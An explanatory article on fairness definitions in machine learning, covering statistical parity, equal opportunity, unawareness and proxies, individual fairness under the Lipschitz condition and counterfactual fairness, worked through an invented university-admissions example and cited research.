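# Individual, counterfactual and procedural definitions of fairness in machine learning

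## What group parity measures and what it misses

Fairness in machine learning is a field of computer science that draws heavily on law and philosophy to ask when a statistical model's decisions about people are fair. These decisions usually concern something people badly want or fear, such as a loan, a job interview, a university place or release on bail. Most of the work has focused on group parity, which is any requirement that a rate, such as approvals or errors, be equal across groups such as men and women. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes these group measures as its primary focus. Researchers have also developed individual, counterfactual and procedural definitions of fairness, partly because they were dissatisfied with group parity.

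### From a record to a decision

The systems in question are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes a person's recorded features, written X (test results, income, address and so on), and returns a decision Ŷ, which is 1 if favourable and 0 if not. Developers do not usually write the rule by hand. They gather past cases for which they have both the features and the true outcome Y, say whether a borrower repaid, and a learning algorithm searches for the function of X that best reproduces those outcomes. The function typically gives a score r(X), an estimate of the chance that Y = 1, and the decision-maker picks a cutoff t:

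Ŷ = 1 if r(X) ≥ t, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise.

This search for patterns cannot distinguish those worth keeping from those created by past unfairness. The screening system at St George's, a medical school in London, was built on records of earlier manual screening, in which staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Non-native speakers made more of those mistakes. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) reports that the system came to link race, birthplace and address to a lower chance of acceptance, and that the link persisted after the applicants' English had improved.

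A protected attribute, usually written A, is a characteristic that decisions should not depend on, such as race or birthplace.

The definitions are easier to compare with a hypothetical example. A university receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, 0 and 1, and group membership is the protected attribute. All applicants take the same test. Scores average 60 in group 0 and 70 in group 1, and in both groups they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose that everyone who scores 65 or more would finish the degree and nobody below 65 would. No real test predicts this perfectly, but the assumption makes it possible to count mistakes exactly. About 309 applicants in group 0 would finish, and 691 in group 1. The university has 659 places, which it can fill by admitting everyone who scores 70 or more.

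### What the parity measures ask

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, equalises the rate of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

With the single cutoff at 70, the university admits 159 people from group 0 and 500 from group 1, which is far from parity. To reach parity with the same number of places, it has to admit about 329 from each group, which means cutoffs of 64.4 for group 0 and 74.4 for group 1.

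A practical advantage of statistical parity is that it can be checked without knowing who would have finished the degree or repaid the mortgage. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Critics' first objection is that the measure ignores outcomes. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that statistical parity forbids even a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome correlates with the protected attribute. If the invented university had 1,000 places instead of 659, it could admit every applicant who would finish and no one who would not. Parity would forbid this, because 309 of the admitted students would come from one group and 691 from the other.

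Their replacement counts only the people who merit the favourable decision. Equal opportunity requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Equal opportunity requires that applicants who would finish the degree have the same chance of a place whichever group they come from. Equalized odds is stricter and requires the same for those who would not finish (Y = 0). Perfect prediction always satisfies both. With 659 places, equal opportunity puts the cutoffs at 68.3 and 71.1, much closer together than statistical parity does.

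| Rule, with 659 places | Cutoff, group 0 | Cutoff, group 1 | Admitted, group 0 | Admitted, group 1 | Share of would-be finishers admitted, group 0 | Share of would-be finishers admitted, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all | 70 | 70 | 159 | 500 | 51% | 72% |
| Statistical parity | 64.4 | 74.4 | 329 | 329 | 100% | 48% |
| Equal opportunity | 68.3 | 71.1 | 203 | 455 | 66% | 66% |

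In the statistical parity row, the university admits about 20 people from group 0 who will drop out and rejects more than half of the people in group 1 who would finish. In the top row, it holds everybody to one standard but still turns away a larger share of the capable applicants in group 0, because more of them are just above the line for finishing and just below the line for admission. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) treats this as a defect of the parity measures, because the distribution of risk will in general differ between groups, and a common threshold will then typically produce different error rates even when the decision-maker has favoured nobody. The same gap can also be read as a burden on group 0 that the university ought to reduce by finding a better test.

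Unlike statistical parity, equal opportunity also requires knowing Y, which the university cannot observe for applicants it rejected.

A decision-maker has to choose among these measures because several of them cannot in general hold together. In the best-known result, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score can meet two conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (the share of a group for whom Y = 1). The first condition is that a score means the same thing in each group, so that 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group, as do people who turn out negative. Statistical parity and equalized odds also conflict. Bargh and colleagues show that the two are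 compatible only with equal base rates or a random classifier, and their mortgage example illustrates the second case. A third of the experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young ones, and the bank's screening selects 30 percent of the payers and 30 percent of the non-payers in both groups. Both measures hold, but the screening is no better than choosing applicants at random.

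### Why deleting the group label does not help

Fairness through unawareness requires only that the inputs exclude the protected attribute A. Any decision rule of the form Ŷ = f(X), where X does not contain A, satisfies this definition.

In the invented university, deleting the group column changes nothing, because the single cutoff at 70 never used it. The top row of the table therefore already shows the result of unawareness. The score still provides information about an applicant's group. An applicant with a score of 45 has an 88 percent probability of belonging to group 0, and guessing every applicant's group from the score alone, splitting at 65, would be right 69 percent of the time. Accuracy rises with more features that differ between the groups by as much as the score does, if each is independent of the others within a group. Four such features, including the score, give 84 percent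 accuracy, and nine give 93 percent. A learning algorithm with a few hundred columns can usually reconstruct the deleted group column.

A permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute is a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a single feature, such as the name on a CV, and a combination of features, such as a browsing history, and calls unawareness ineffective because of such proxies. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues made the same point earlier in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They argued that deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, and cited an informal study that had inferred this from the stated preferences of a man's male friends.

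How much information makes an input a proxy worth worrying about is harder to say. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, works on lending and looks at the most revealing part of a feature instead of its average correlation. With Z = 1 for members of the group under test, the feature X counts as a proxy when

max P(Z = 1 | X) ≥ T,

where the maximum runs over regions of X's values and T is a threshold. A feature that says little about most people can still fail, if one of its values singles out members of the group. Sharma also adjusts T to the size of the group. A flat threshold of 95 percent would demand evidence of 19 to 1 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 to 1 for one that makes up 3 percent, so proxies for small minorities would tend to slip through.

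No such test settles which proxies to remove. The admissions score would look suspicious on many settings of T, but it is also the only information the university has for its decisions. Sharma notes that lenders have agreed to treat credit scores as acceptable even though they clearly differ between demographic groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Algorithmic Fairness* sets out several rival accounts of what a proxy is. On one account, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected attribute. A US ZIP code would then not be a proxy for race in lending, since it also reflects income and wealth. Many people will find that strange, given how American neighbourhoods came to be segregated.

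### Three ways to satisfy parity and wrong people anyway

Unawareness fails when other inputs reveal group membership. Statistical parity addresses this problem by constraining the outcomes, whatever inputs produced them. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this merit, but they describe three cases in which statistical parity holds and individuals still have an obvious complaint.

The first arises from ignorance. Suppose that in one group's culture the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. An organisation that wants the most talented people, but knows only the majority's habits, selects people in finance. It may take equal proportions from both groups and still pick the wrong members of one of them. Unawareness makes this worse, because the mistake comes from ignoring which group a person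 belongs to.

In the second case, a decision-maker who would rather not deal with a group deliberately selects its unqualified members, waits for them to fail, and cites their record as a reason to exclude the group in future. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They concede that it is senseless behaviour, but mention a milder variant that apparently occurs in hiring, where firms make sure that enough minority candidates get interviews but take less care to pick the strongest ones. The same pattern can arise without malice. The invented university could pick its 329 students from group 1 by score and its 329 from group 0 at random, perhaps because it has never learned to read their applications. Statistical parity would hold exactly, but all the students from group 1 would finish and only about 100 of those from group 0 would. Hardt and colleagues observe that a classifier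 with little training data on one group can also end up choosing well from one group and poorly from the other, without anyone intending it.

The third case is that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. An advertiser can show an advertisement to members of a minority who are likely to want the product and to an equal proportion of other people who are very unlikely to want it. This satisfies parity, but hardly anyone outside the minority clicks. Dwork and colleagues also imagine an advertiser who must observe parity for people with HIV but wants to avoid those with AIDS. The advertiser puts everyone with AIDS into a category with a matching proportion of HIV-negative people and refuses to deal with anyone in it. HIV-positive and HIV-negative people are then refused at equal rates, although everyone with AIDS is excluded.

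These thought experiments don't show how often such cases occur, but one coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that statistical parity is sufficient for fairness. Equal opportunity works better in the first two cases. At the university that picks at random, 33 percent of the applicants in group 0 who would finish are admitted, against 48 percent in group 1, and anyone with reliable data on who would finish could see the gap. Equal opportunity doesn't address the third case, because it too constrains only the groups that somebody has thought to name. Naming more groups soon leaves too few people in each. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, or about two applicants per combination at the invented university.

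Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their own proposal, equal opportunity. Like statistical parity, it is "oblivious", meaning that it depends only on the joint statistics of the decision, the outcome and the protected attribute, and not on what the features mean or how the decision was made. They prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations that share all of those statistics but differ in how the features, the outcome and the attribute depend on one another. Those differences might well lead people to judge one situation fair and the other not.

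### Rules in place of rates

The alternative definitions use information that the oblivious measures leave out. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in the same paper, requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions, with a cap (the Lipschitz condition) on how far two people's chances may differ. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. This is worked out in a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes. Procedural fairness requires that the decision come from an acceptable procedure, whatever the decision turns out to be. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) takes the idea from philosophy and psychology and notes that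 machine learning research has given it little attention.

That last rule rests on a distinction between fair outcomes and fair procedures. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) calls the first distributive fairness, which concerns who gets what, and the second procedural fairness, which concerns how the decision-maker arrived at that outcome. Two universities could admit the same 659 people, one by reading test scores and the other by working through a list of family donors, and comparing their admission or error rates would show no difference between them.

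## Individual fairness: similar people are treated similarly

Dwork and colleagues developed individual fairness for situations where people have little reason to trust the decision-maker. Their main example came from a 2010 newspaper article about a network that tracked people's browsing, location and shopping and assigned each person to one of 66 market segments. The credit card company Capital One used these segments to decide which cards to show each visitor to its website. This raised fears of steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers.

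### A guarantee to each person

In the proposal, a trusted data owner, here the tracking network, holds the records and assigns people to outcomes. The company, which Dwork and colleagues call the vendor, can supply a table of how much it would lose from each outcome for each person. The data owner then looks for the assignment that minimizes the vendor's loss while treating similar people similarly. This constraint applies whether the vendor's table reflects heavy investment in market research or simply a dislike of some customers. The vendor also benefits because it no longer has to worry about the regulator.

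Group parity constrains only the average outcome for each group. Individual fairness applies to every pair of applicants, and the difference between their chances of admission may not exceed the distance between them, which measures how dissimilar they are. The hypothetical university that picked group 1 by score and group 0 at random satisfies statistical parity exactly, but it violates individual fairness because an applicant with a score of 90 is certain of a place in group 1 and has a 33 percent chance in group 0.

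Individual fairness also rules out what Dwork and colleagues call reverse tokenism. A bank that wants to reject minority applicants can also reject one outstanding applicant from the majority, then cite that case when accused of discrimination. A single rejection hardly changes the group approval rates, but it violates individual fairness because the token applicant is treated worse than others with equally good records.

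### The Lipschitz condition

The formal rule is that, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M is the decision rule, which gives each person a probability for each possible outcome. For example, M(x) might be a 70 percent chance of a loan and a 30 percent chance of refusal. D is a distance between two such sets of probabilities. The similarity metric d is the distance between the two people for the task at hand, and it is 0 when they do not differ in any way that matters. Dwork and colleagues place only three mathematical requirements on d: it can't be negative, it must be the same in both directions, and the distance from a person to themselves must be 0. The condition is named after Lipschitz functions in analysis, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input.

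M assigns probabilities because a yes-or-no rule can almost never satisfy the condition. Under a yes-or-no rule, two people get either the same decision, at distance 0, or opposite decisions, at distance 1, so anyone closer than 1 to a successful applicant must also succeed. If applicants with adjacent test scores count as close, accepting somebody with 70 requires accepting somebody with 69, then 68, and so on down to the lowest score. Probabilities avoid this because they can decrease gradually from one score to the next.

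Requiring individual fairness leads to more dropouts in the university example from the previous section. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the gap between their scores divided by 20, capped at 1. An applicant's chance of admission can then rise by at most 5 percentage points per mark. Of the fair rules that fill the 659 places, the one with the fewest dropouts rejects everyone scoring below about 60.6, admits everyone above 80.6, and increases the chance of admission linearly in between. It admits about 180 people from group 0 and 479 from group 1. About 33 of those admitted will drop out, compared with none under the single cutoff at 70. Group membership doesn't affect an applicant's chance, because two people with the same score are at distance 0 and must have the same chance.

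Under this rule, an applicant who scores 75 has a 72 percent chance of winning the draw and one who scores 65 has a 22 percent chance, so the first can lose while the second wins. The condition applies to chances before the draw, so even two identical applicants can get opposite results. Some people will find a lottery between applicants with similar scores fairer than a strict cutoff at 70, and others will think that an applicant who scores 75 and loses the draw has been cheated.

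### Two ways to compare chances

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The first is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in the chance of each outcome o and halves the sum:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|.

With only two outcomes, this is simply the gap between the two approval chances. The second choice looks at ratios and takes the outcome for which they are most extreme:

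D_∞(P, Q) = the largest value of |ln(P(o)/Q(o))| over all outcomes o.

The two can disagree a great deal about small chances.

| Two people's approval chances | Total variation | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1% and 6% | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| 0% and 5% | 0.05 | infinite |

Total variation never exceeds 1, so whoever writes the metric has to scale it to put very different people close to 1 apart, which Dwork and colleagues consider a weakness. The log-ratio has no upper limit, and a distance well above 1 imposes only a weak constraint. They take the log-ratio from differential privacy, which guarantees that a database's published results hardly change when one person's record changes.

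For the same metric, the log-ratio version is the stricter of the two, because D_tv is never larger than D_∞. It requires x's chance of any outcome to be at most e^d(x, y) times y's chance of it. An awkward consequence is that a lender that gives one person no chance of a loan must also give no chance to anyone at a finite distance from that person, because any multiple of zero is zero.

### The best decision rule that is still fair

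Many rules satisfy the condition, and the vendor's losses pick out one of them. Let L(x, o) be the vendor's loss when person x gets outcome o. The data owner solves this problem:

minimise the average over all people x of Σ M(x)(o) · L(x, o), summing over outcomes o,

subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, with each person's chances non-negative and adding up to 1.

The chances are the unknowns, and the loss is a weighted sum of them. Under either choice of D, the fairness condition reduces to a set of linear inequalities. The problem is therefore a linear program, and efficient solvers for linear programs have long existed.

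Take three applicants for a loan, A, B and C, and use total variation. The distance from A to B is 0.1, from B to C 0.3, and from A to C 0.4. The lender gains 1 by approving A, loses 2 by approving C, and is indifferent to B. Writing p for each person's chance of approval, the lender wants to

maximise p_A − 2p_C, subject to |p_A − p_B| ≤ 0.1, |p_B − p_C| ≤ 0.3 and |p_A − p_C| ≤ 0.4.

Without the condition, the lender would approve A, refuse C and gain 1. The condition keeps A's chance of approval within 0.4 of C's. Raising both chances by 0.1 would gain the lender 0.1 from A but lose it 0.2 on C, so the lender leaves C's chance at 0 and sets A's at 0.4. B's chance must then be within 0.1 of A's and within 0.3 of C's, so it must be 0.3. The expected gain is 0.4.

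| Distances AB, BC, AC | Loss from approving C | Chance for A | Chance for B | Chance for C | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The second row halves every distance. A is still four times as far from C as from B, so the relative similarities are unchanged, but A's chance of a loan falls by half. In the third row, the distances are two and a half times the original ones, and the lender gets everything it wanted. The scale of the metric is therefore a separate policy choice, and a regulator who decides only which people are more alike than others has not decided how much the lender must give up.

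The last row keeps the original metric and makes C a less costly customer. The lender now gains by approving C more often than not, because it can then approve A every time. Dwork and colleagues stress that the same metric can be used with different objectives. For example, a metric of creditworthiness can serve both an advertiser who wants customers with good credit and one who wants customers with poor credit.

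Differences in scale also cause problems in research practice. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict several things at once from hospital records, such as death and length of stay. Researchers commonly test such models by measuring how far gaps between predictions exceed a tolerance. They derive the tolerance from the distances inside each model, so a model that happens to spread patients further apart faces a more lenient test. On the intensive-care database MIMIC-III, the tolerances of four training methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. On a second database, eICU, one method moved from last of seven to first when all were held to the same tolerance. That change in ranking depends on small differences, since the methods listed in the paper scored between 0.300 and 0.316 over three runs. The test also compares predictions across different tasks,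 so it is only loosely related to the original condition. Despite these limitations, the general point holds that fairness scores computed on different scales aren't comparable.

### Treating everyone equally badly

The condition limits differences in treatment but doesn't require that anyone be treated well. A rule that gives everybody the same chances always satisfies it, because the left-hand side is then 0 for every pair and distances are never negative. A lender can therefore satisfy it by refusing every applicant, and an advertiser by showing every visitor the worse of two credit cards. Dwork and colleagues accept the second case as fair because all individuals are treated identically, and object only that it ignores the vendor's interests.

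In this framework, the vendor's own losses are supposed to stop it from refusing everyone, since a lender that makes no loans makes no money. This works only some of the time. If the three-applicant example uses the log-ratio distance instead, A's probability of getting a loan can be at most e^0.4, or about 1.5, times C's. For each unit of probability it gives C, the lender loses 2 and can earn at most about 1.5 from A, so the most profitable fair rule is to lend to nobody.

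A hostile vendor can also exploit the fact that the condition doesn't specify how well people must be treated. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, and a metric, based on something like credit scores, that separates everyone into two distant clusters. The low-score cluster contains nine-tenths of the minority and an equal number of other people. People in the high-score cluster see an attractive loan offer, and those in the low-score cluster see a more modest one. A vendor who wants to get rid of the minority can replace the modest offer with an insulting one. This drives away 90 percent of the minority and 10 percent of everyone else, but it still satisfies the condition because everyone in the low-score cluster gets the same treatment.

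The guarantee against an untrusted vendor is limited. Dwork and colleagues prove that fairness survives post-processing, meaning that if the data owner assigns people to categories fairly, anything the vendor then does based only on the category is also fair. The insulting advertisement therefore counts as fair. The vendor still cannot distinguish between people whom the metric places close together, so the protection depends on the quality of the metric.

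### Where the metric comes from

Dwork and colleagues say that the metric should ideally capture the truth about who is similar for the task. Where nobody knows that truth, the metric should be the best approximation that society has agreed on. They want it to be public and open to discussion and continual refinement, and they expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. The vendor could still keep its business aims private, even though the metric would be public.

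Dwork and colleagues also argue that metrics for comparing people already exist. Lenders use credit scores, and colleges combine grades with test results, usually without publishing the details. Some admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, which in effect moves those students closer to others with higher raw scores. They cite a cardiology project that used heart sounds, scans and physicians' reports to help doctors find past patients similar to the current one.

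The "awareness" in the title of "Fairness Through Awareness" comes from the metric, which may take protected attributes into account. The paper gives the example of a minority whose most talented students go into science while the majority's go into finance. A well-informed metric would put a top science student from the minority close to a top finance student from the majority. An organisation that had to treat the two alike could no longer recruit only from finance.

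They call the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of the framework, and it has remained so. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) write that the lack of a metric has prevented widespread adoption. They try to learn one by asking experts which of two people a third person resembles more.

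### Fairness for most pairs

Even with a perfect metric, the linear program covers only the people in the data. For the university's 2,000 applicants, it constrains about two million pairs, but the solution does not cover next year's applicants. A learning algorithm has to produce a rule that also applies to people outside the data. Rothblum and Yona (2018) point out in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that the strict condition does not carry over from a sample to the population. A rule can be perfectly fair to everyone in the training data and still mistreat a small group that the sample missed.

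Rothblum and Yona also prove that requiring perfect fairness can make it practically impossible to learn an accurate rule. Their proof uses two metrics. Under the first, any two people are at distance 1, so every rule is fair. Under the second, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite true outcome. A perfectly fair rule must give both members of a pair the same chance of a positive prediction, so on average it is no more accurate than a coin toss. A cryptographic generator hides the pairs, so no algorithm can tell in a reasonable time which metric it has. An algorithm that must never violate the fairness condition therefore has to allow for the second metric, and does little better than a coin toss even when the first applies and a simple, accurate rule exists. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and Rothblum and Yona concede that the metrics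 are contrived. It rules out an efficient method that works for every metric, but leaves open what is feasible for ordinary ones.

Their remedy is to tolerate a few violations. Write h(x) for person x's chance of the favourable decision. A rule is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if, for two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population,

P( |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ) ≤ α.

Any pair may exceed the limit by up to γ, and a share α of pairs may exceed it by more. Setting both to 0 essentially restores the original condition. The relaxed condition does carry over from sample to population. If a large enough random sample meets it, then with high probability the population meets it with slightly larger α and γ. Rothblum and Yona use this to build efficient learning algorithms for linear and logistic regression. Because a rule that treats everyone the same is trivially fair, they also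 require the learned rule to be nearly as accurate as the best rule that meets a somewhat tighter version of the condition.

This definition no longer protects every individual. With α at 0.01, the university could reject ten of its 2,000 applicants whatever their scores, because pairs that include at least one of the ten make up just under 1 percent of all pairs. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that individuals and small groups lose their protection. The definition still guarantees fairness, on average, to every group whose share of the population is well above α. Nobody has to name those groups in advance, which is an advantage over group parity.

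Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, start from a different difficulty. A panel of experts might judge the distance for a few thousand pairs of people, but not for every pair in a population. Their relaxation, metric multifairness, applies the condition to averages. For every set S of pairs in a chosen collection, it requires that

average gap in treatment over S ≤ average distance over S + τ,

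where τ is a small allowance. The number of expert judgments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets in the collection, so the collection can be enormous.

A coarse collection of comparisons gives weak protection. Kim and colleagues describe two populations, the first of which has better credit overall, so the average distance between them is large. If the collection contains only the comparison between these populations, a lender may favour everyone in the first over everyone in the second, even when the person favoured is unqualified and the other is qualified. They therefore recommend a rich collection, such as every set of pairs that a short combination of features can pick out. If one of those sets consists mostly of similar pairs, most of its pairs must also come close to meeting the individual condition. This guarantee does not cover people who are similar in a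 way that no short combination of features describes.

A newer relaxation makes the comparison around each person. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare a person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for nearby people, in which closer neighbours count for more:

score for person i = | f(x_i) − Σ_j P_ij f(x_j) |.

Here f is the model's prediction and P_ij is the weight of neighbour j, with each person's weights adding up to 1. A high score identifies a person whose prediction differs greatly from their neighbours' predictions, whereas a list of pairs that violate the Lipschitz condition does not show which person in each pair was treated unfairly. If every neighbouring pair meets the condition, all the scores are small. But small scores do not guarantee that every pair meets it, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel.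 For example, a person with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours at 0.1 and 0.9 has a perfect score of 0. A person with no neighbours also scores 0, which is worrying because unusual people are the most likely to have none.

Zhao and Ng trained models with a penalty on this score and tested them on seven datasets covering income, reoffending, salaries, medical charges and survival times. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, they measured the share of people whose predictions differed from their neighbours' average by more than 0.005. This share was 18.1 and 17.7 percent for the two versions of the new penalty, 18.0 percent for an older penalty on pairs, and 50 percent for a rival method. Accuracy, averaged over high and low earners, was between 73 and 74 percent for the first three and 77 percent for the rival method. Results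 against the pairwise penalty were mixed in the other tests, so the new penalty's main contribution is the score for each person.

### Partial similarity and language models

*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to graphs, which are networks of linked items such as publications or products, when the similarity of only some pairs is known. The method alternates between two steps. It first trains a neural network with a penalty for treating the two items in a known similar pair differently. A second model then predicts which other pairs are similar and adds its top predictions and some random pairs to the list, and training resumes.

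Salganik and colleagues tested their method on six graphs, including citation networks, Amazon purchases and the photo-sharing site Flickr, and compared it with four existing methods. On a combined score of accuracy and fairness, it came first on five graphs and second on Flickr. A high combined score can hide a large loss of accuracy. On the Coauthor graph, the total disparity between similar items fell from about 32,600 to 2,800, but F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Penalising only the known pairs reduced the disparity to about 8,000, with an F1 of 0.88. The researchers computed the similarities from the items' features and then hid most of them, so the experiment shows that a model can fill in missing similarities of that kind. Human judgments of who resembles whom may be much less regular.

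In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) put the Lipschitz condition into the instructions for a language model. They took 1,273 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA and paired each with the question most similar to it in wording and content. They gave both questions to the model, Qwen3-14B, together and instructed it to extract the decisive clinical features, score each possible answer, give similar cases similar scores, and disregard age, sex and race unless they mattered clinically. In one pair, two women aged 43 and 48 had jaundice and liver damage after an appendectomy abroad, with the same test results, and the model correctly identified the anaesthetic as the cause in both cases.

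Accuracy rose from 68 percent with one question at a time to 84 percent with paired questions and a fairness instruction. This large gain is hard to attribute to fairness, because the new procedure also gave the model a second relevant case to read, a structured way of reasoning, and a further review whenever its answers to the same question disagreed. Wang and colleagues did not test paired questions without the fairness instruction, which would have separated these effects. They also did not count how often similar cases got different scores, and a prompt, unlike the linear program, cannot enforce the condition. Wang and colleagues describe their results as "not always stable".

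## Counterfactual fairness: the decision would not change with race or sex

Individual fairness compares each person with other people, so somebody has to decide which people are similar. Counterfactual fairness compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person who has a different race or sex and otherwise differs only in what race or sex affected. Working out that version's record requires a theory of how race or sex affects the rest of the record.

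### Why past records need a causal account

Kusner and colleagues start from the worry that past discrimination shapes training data, including the outcomes that a model learns to predict. In one of their examples, a city wants to estimate crime rates by neighbourhood to decide where to send police. Its analyst marks everyone on a register of residents who has an arrest record. Because housing is segregated, race influences where people live, and police make more arrests where there are more police. Residents of different races may therefore break the law equally often and still have very different arrest records. Equal opportunity would not help, because it compares how a classifier treats people with the same label, and the labels reflect where police patrol.

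In a second example, suppose a bank can predict perfectly who will default on a loan. Some applicants are unemployed because they lack qualifications, and others because an employer refused to hire people of their race. Both groups are more likely to default. A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity, but Kusner and colleagues reject this one because some of the defaults result from prejudice that the applicants could not control. Both groups are recorded as "unemployed", so separating the part due to discrimination from the rest requires an account of what caused the unemployment.

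The bank could reply that it did not create the prejudice but will still lose the money. Kusner and colleagues concede that the requirement may seem unfair to banks. They respond, without presenting evidence, that fair lending could, for example, increase the number of successful businesses owned by women and so gradually weaken the discrimination that caused the problem.

### Causal models, graphs and interventions

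A causal model has three parts, written (U, V, F). V is the set of observable variables, such as a person's race, test score and income. U is the set of background variables, which nobody observes and which no variable in V causes. F is a set of equations, one for each observable variable:

V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i).

Here pa_i are the parents of V_i, meaning the observable variables that directly cause it, and U_i are the background variables that affect it. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child and contains no loops. The descendants of a variable are all the variables reachable from it by following the arrows forwards.

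The invented university needs only a small model. Let A be an applicant's group (0 or 1) and X the test score, which averages 60 in group 0 and 70 in group 1. Let U be everything else that puts an applicant above or below the group average. Then

X = 60 + 10A + U,

and the graph is A → X ← U. The equation contains a strong assumption, namely that belonging to group 0 costs every applicant exactly 10 marks, perhaps because of worse schools. Somebody who thought that the gap had another origin would write a different equation and get different answers below.

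An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, much as an experimenter assigns a treatment. This differs from observing that value. An applicant who scores 80 probably belongs to group 1, but if a clerk changes an applicant's score to 80, the applicant's group stays the same, because the arrow runs from group to score.

A counterfactual applies an intervention to one person whose actual record is known. The notation Y_{Z←z}(u) stands for the value Y would have had for a person with background factors u if Z had been z.

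### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every record X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the protected attribute could take. The left side is the chance of prediction y for a person with this record. The right side is the chance of the same prediction for the same person if the protected attribute had been a′. Both sides are conditional on the actual record, because that record is the evidence about who the person is.

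The definition does not require accurate predictions. A university that rejected everyone would satisfy it, just as it would satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

### Abduction, action and prediction

The calculation takes three steps. Consider an applicant from group 0 who scored 65.

1. Abduction uses the record to infer the background factors. Since 65 = 60 + U, this applicant has U = 5.
2. Action replaces the equation for the protected attribute, so that A = 1.
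3. Prediction solves the remaining equations with U unchanged. The applicant would have scored 70 + 5 = 75.

| | As a member of group 0 | If the applicant had been in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Background factor U | 5 | 5 |
| Test score | 65 | 75 |
| Decision if the university admits scores of 70 or more | Rejected | Admitted |
| Decision if the university admits U of 4.4 or more | Admitted | Admitted |

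A cutoff of 70 on the score is therefore unfair to this applicant, while a cutoff on U is fair to everyone. A cutoff of 4.4 on U fills the 659 places. It is equivalent to a score cutoff of 64.4 in group 0 and 74.4 in group 1, the same cutoffs that statistical parity produced, although researchers dispute how far counterfactual fairness and statistical parity coincide in general.

The fair rule can lead to different decisions for applicants with the same score. An applicant from group 1 who scored 65 has U = −5, and the university rejects that applicant while admitting the one from group 0 with the same score. This violates individual fairness if similarity is measured by score, but not if it is measured by U. Kusner and colleagues note that treating people with the same fair characteristics equally can satisfy both individual and counterfactual fairness.

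Editing the sex or race in a person's record can't replace a causal model, because it leaves unchanged other attributes that sex or race may influence. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) illustrate this in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* with a 27-year-old man who has an income of 65,000 and whom a classifier gives a 60 percent chance of a loan. Changing "male" to "female" in his record keeps the income at 65,000, but sex influences job opportunities, so he would probably have earned a different amount had he been a woman. In the university example, changing the applicant's group but leaving the score at 65 would make the cutoff of 70 look fair, because the applicant would be rejected either way.

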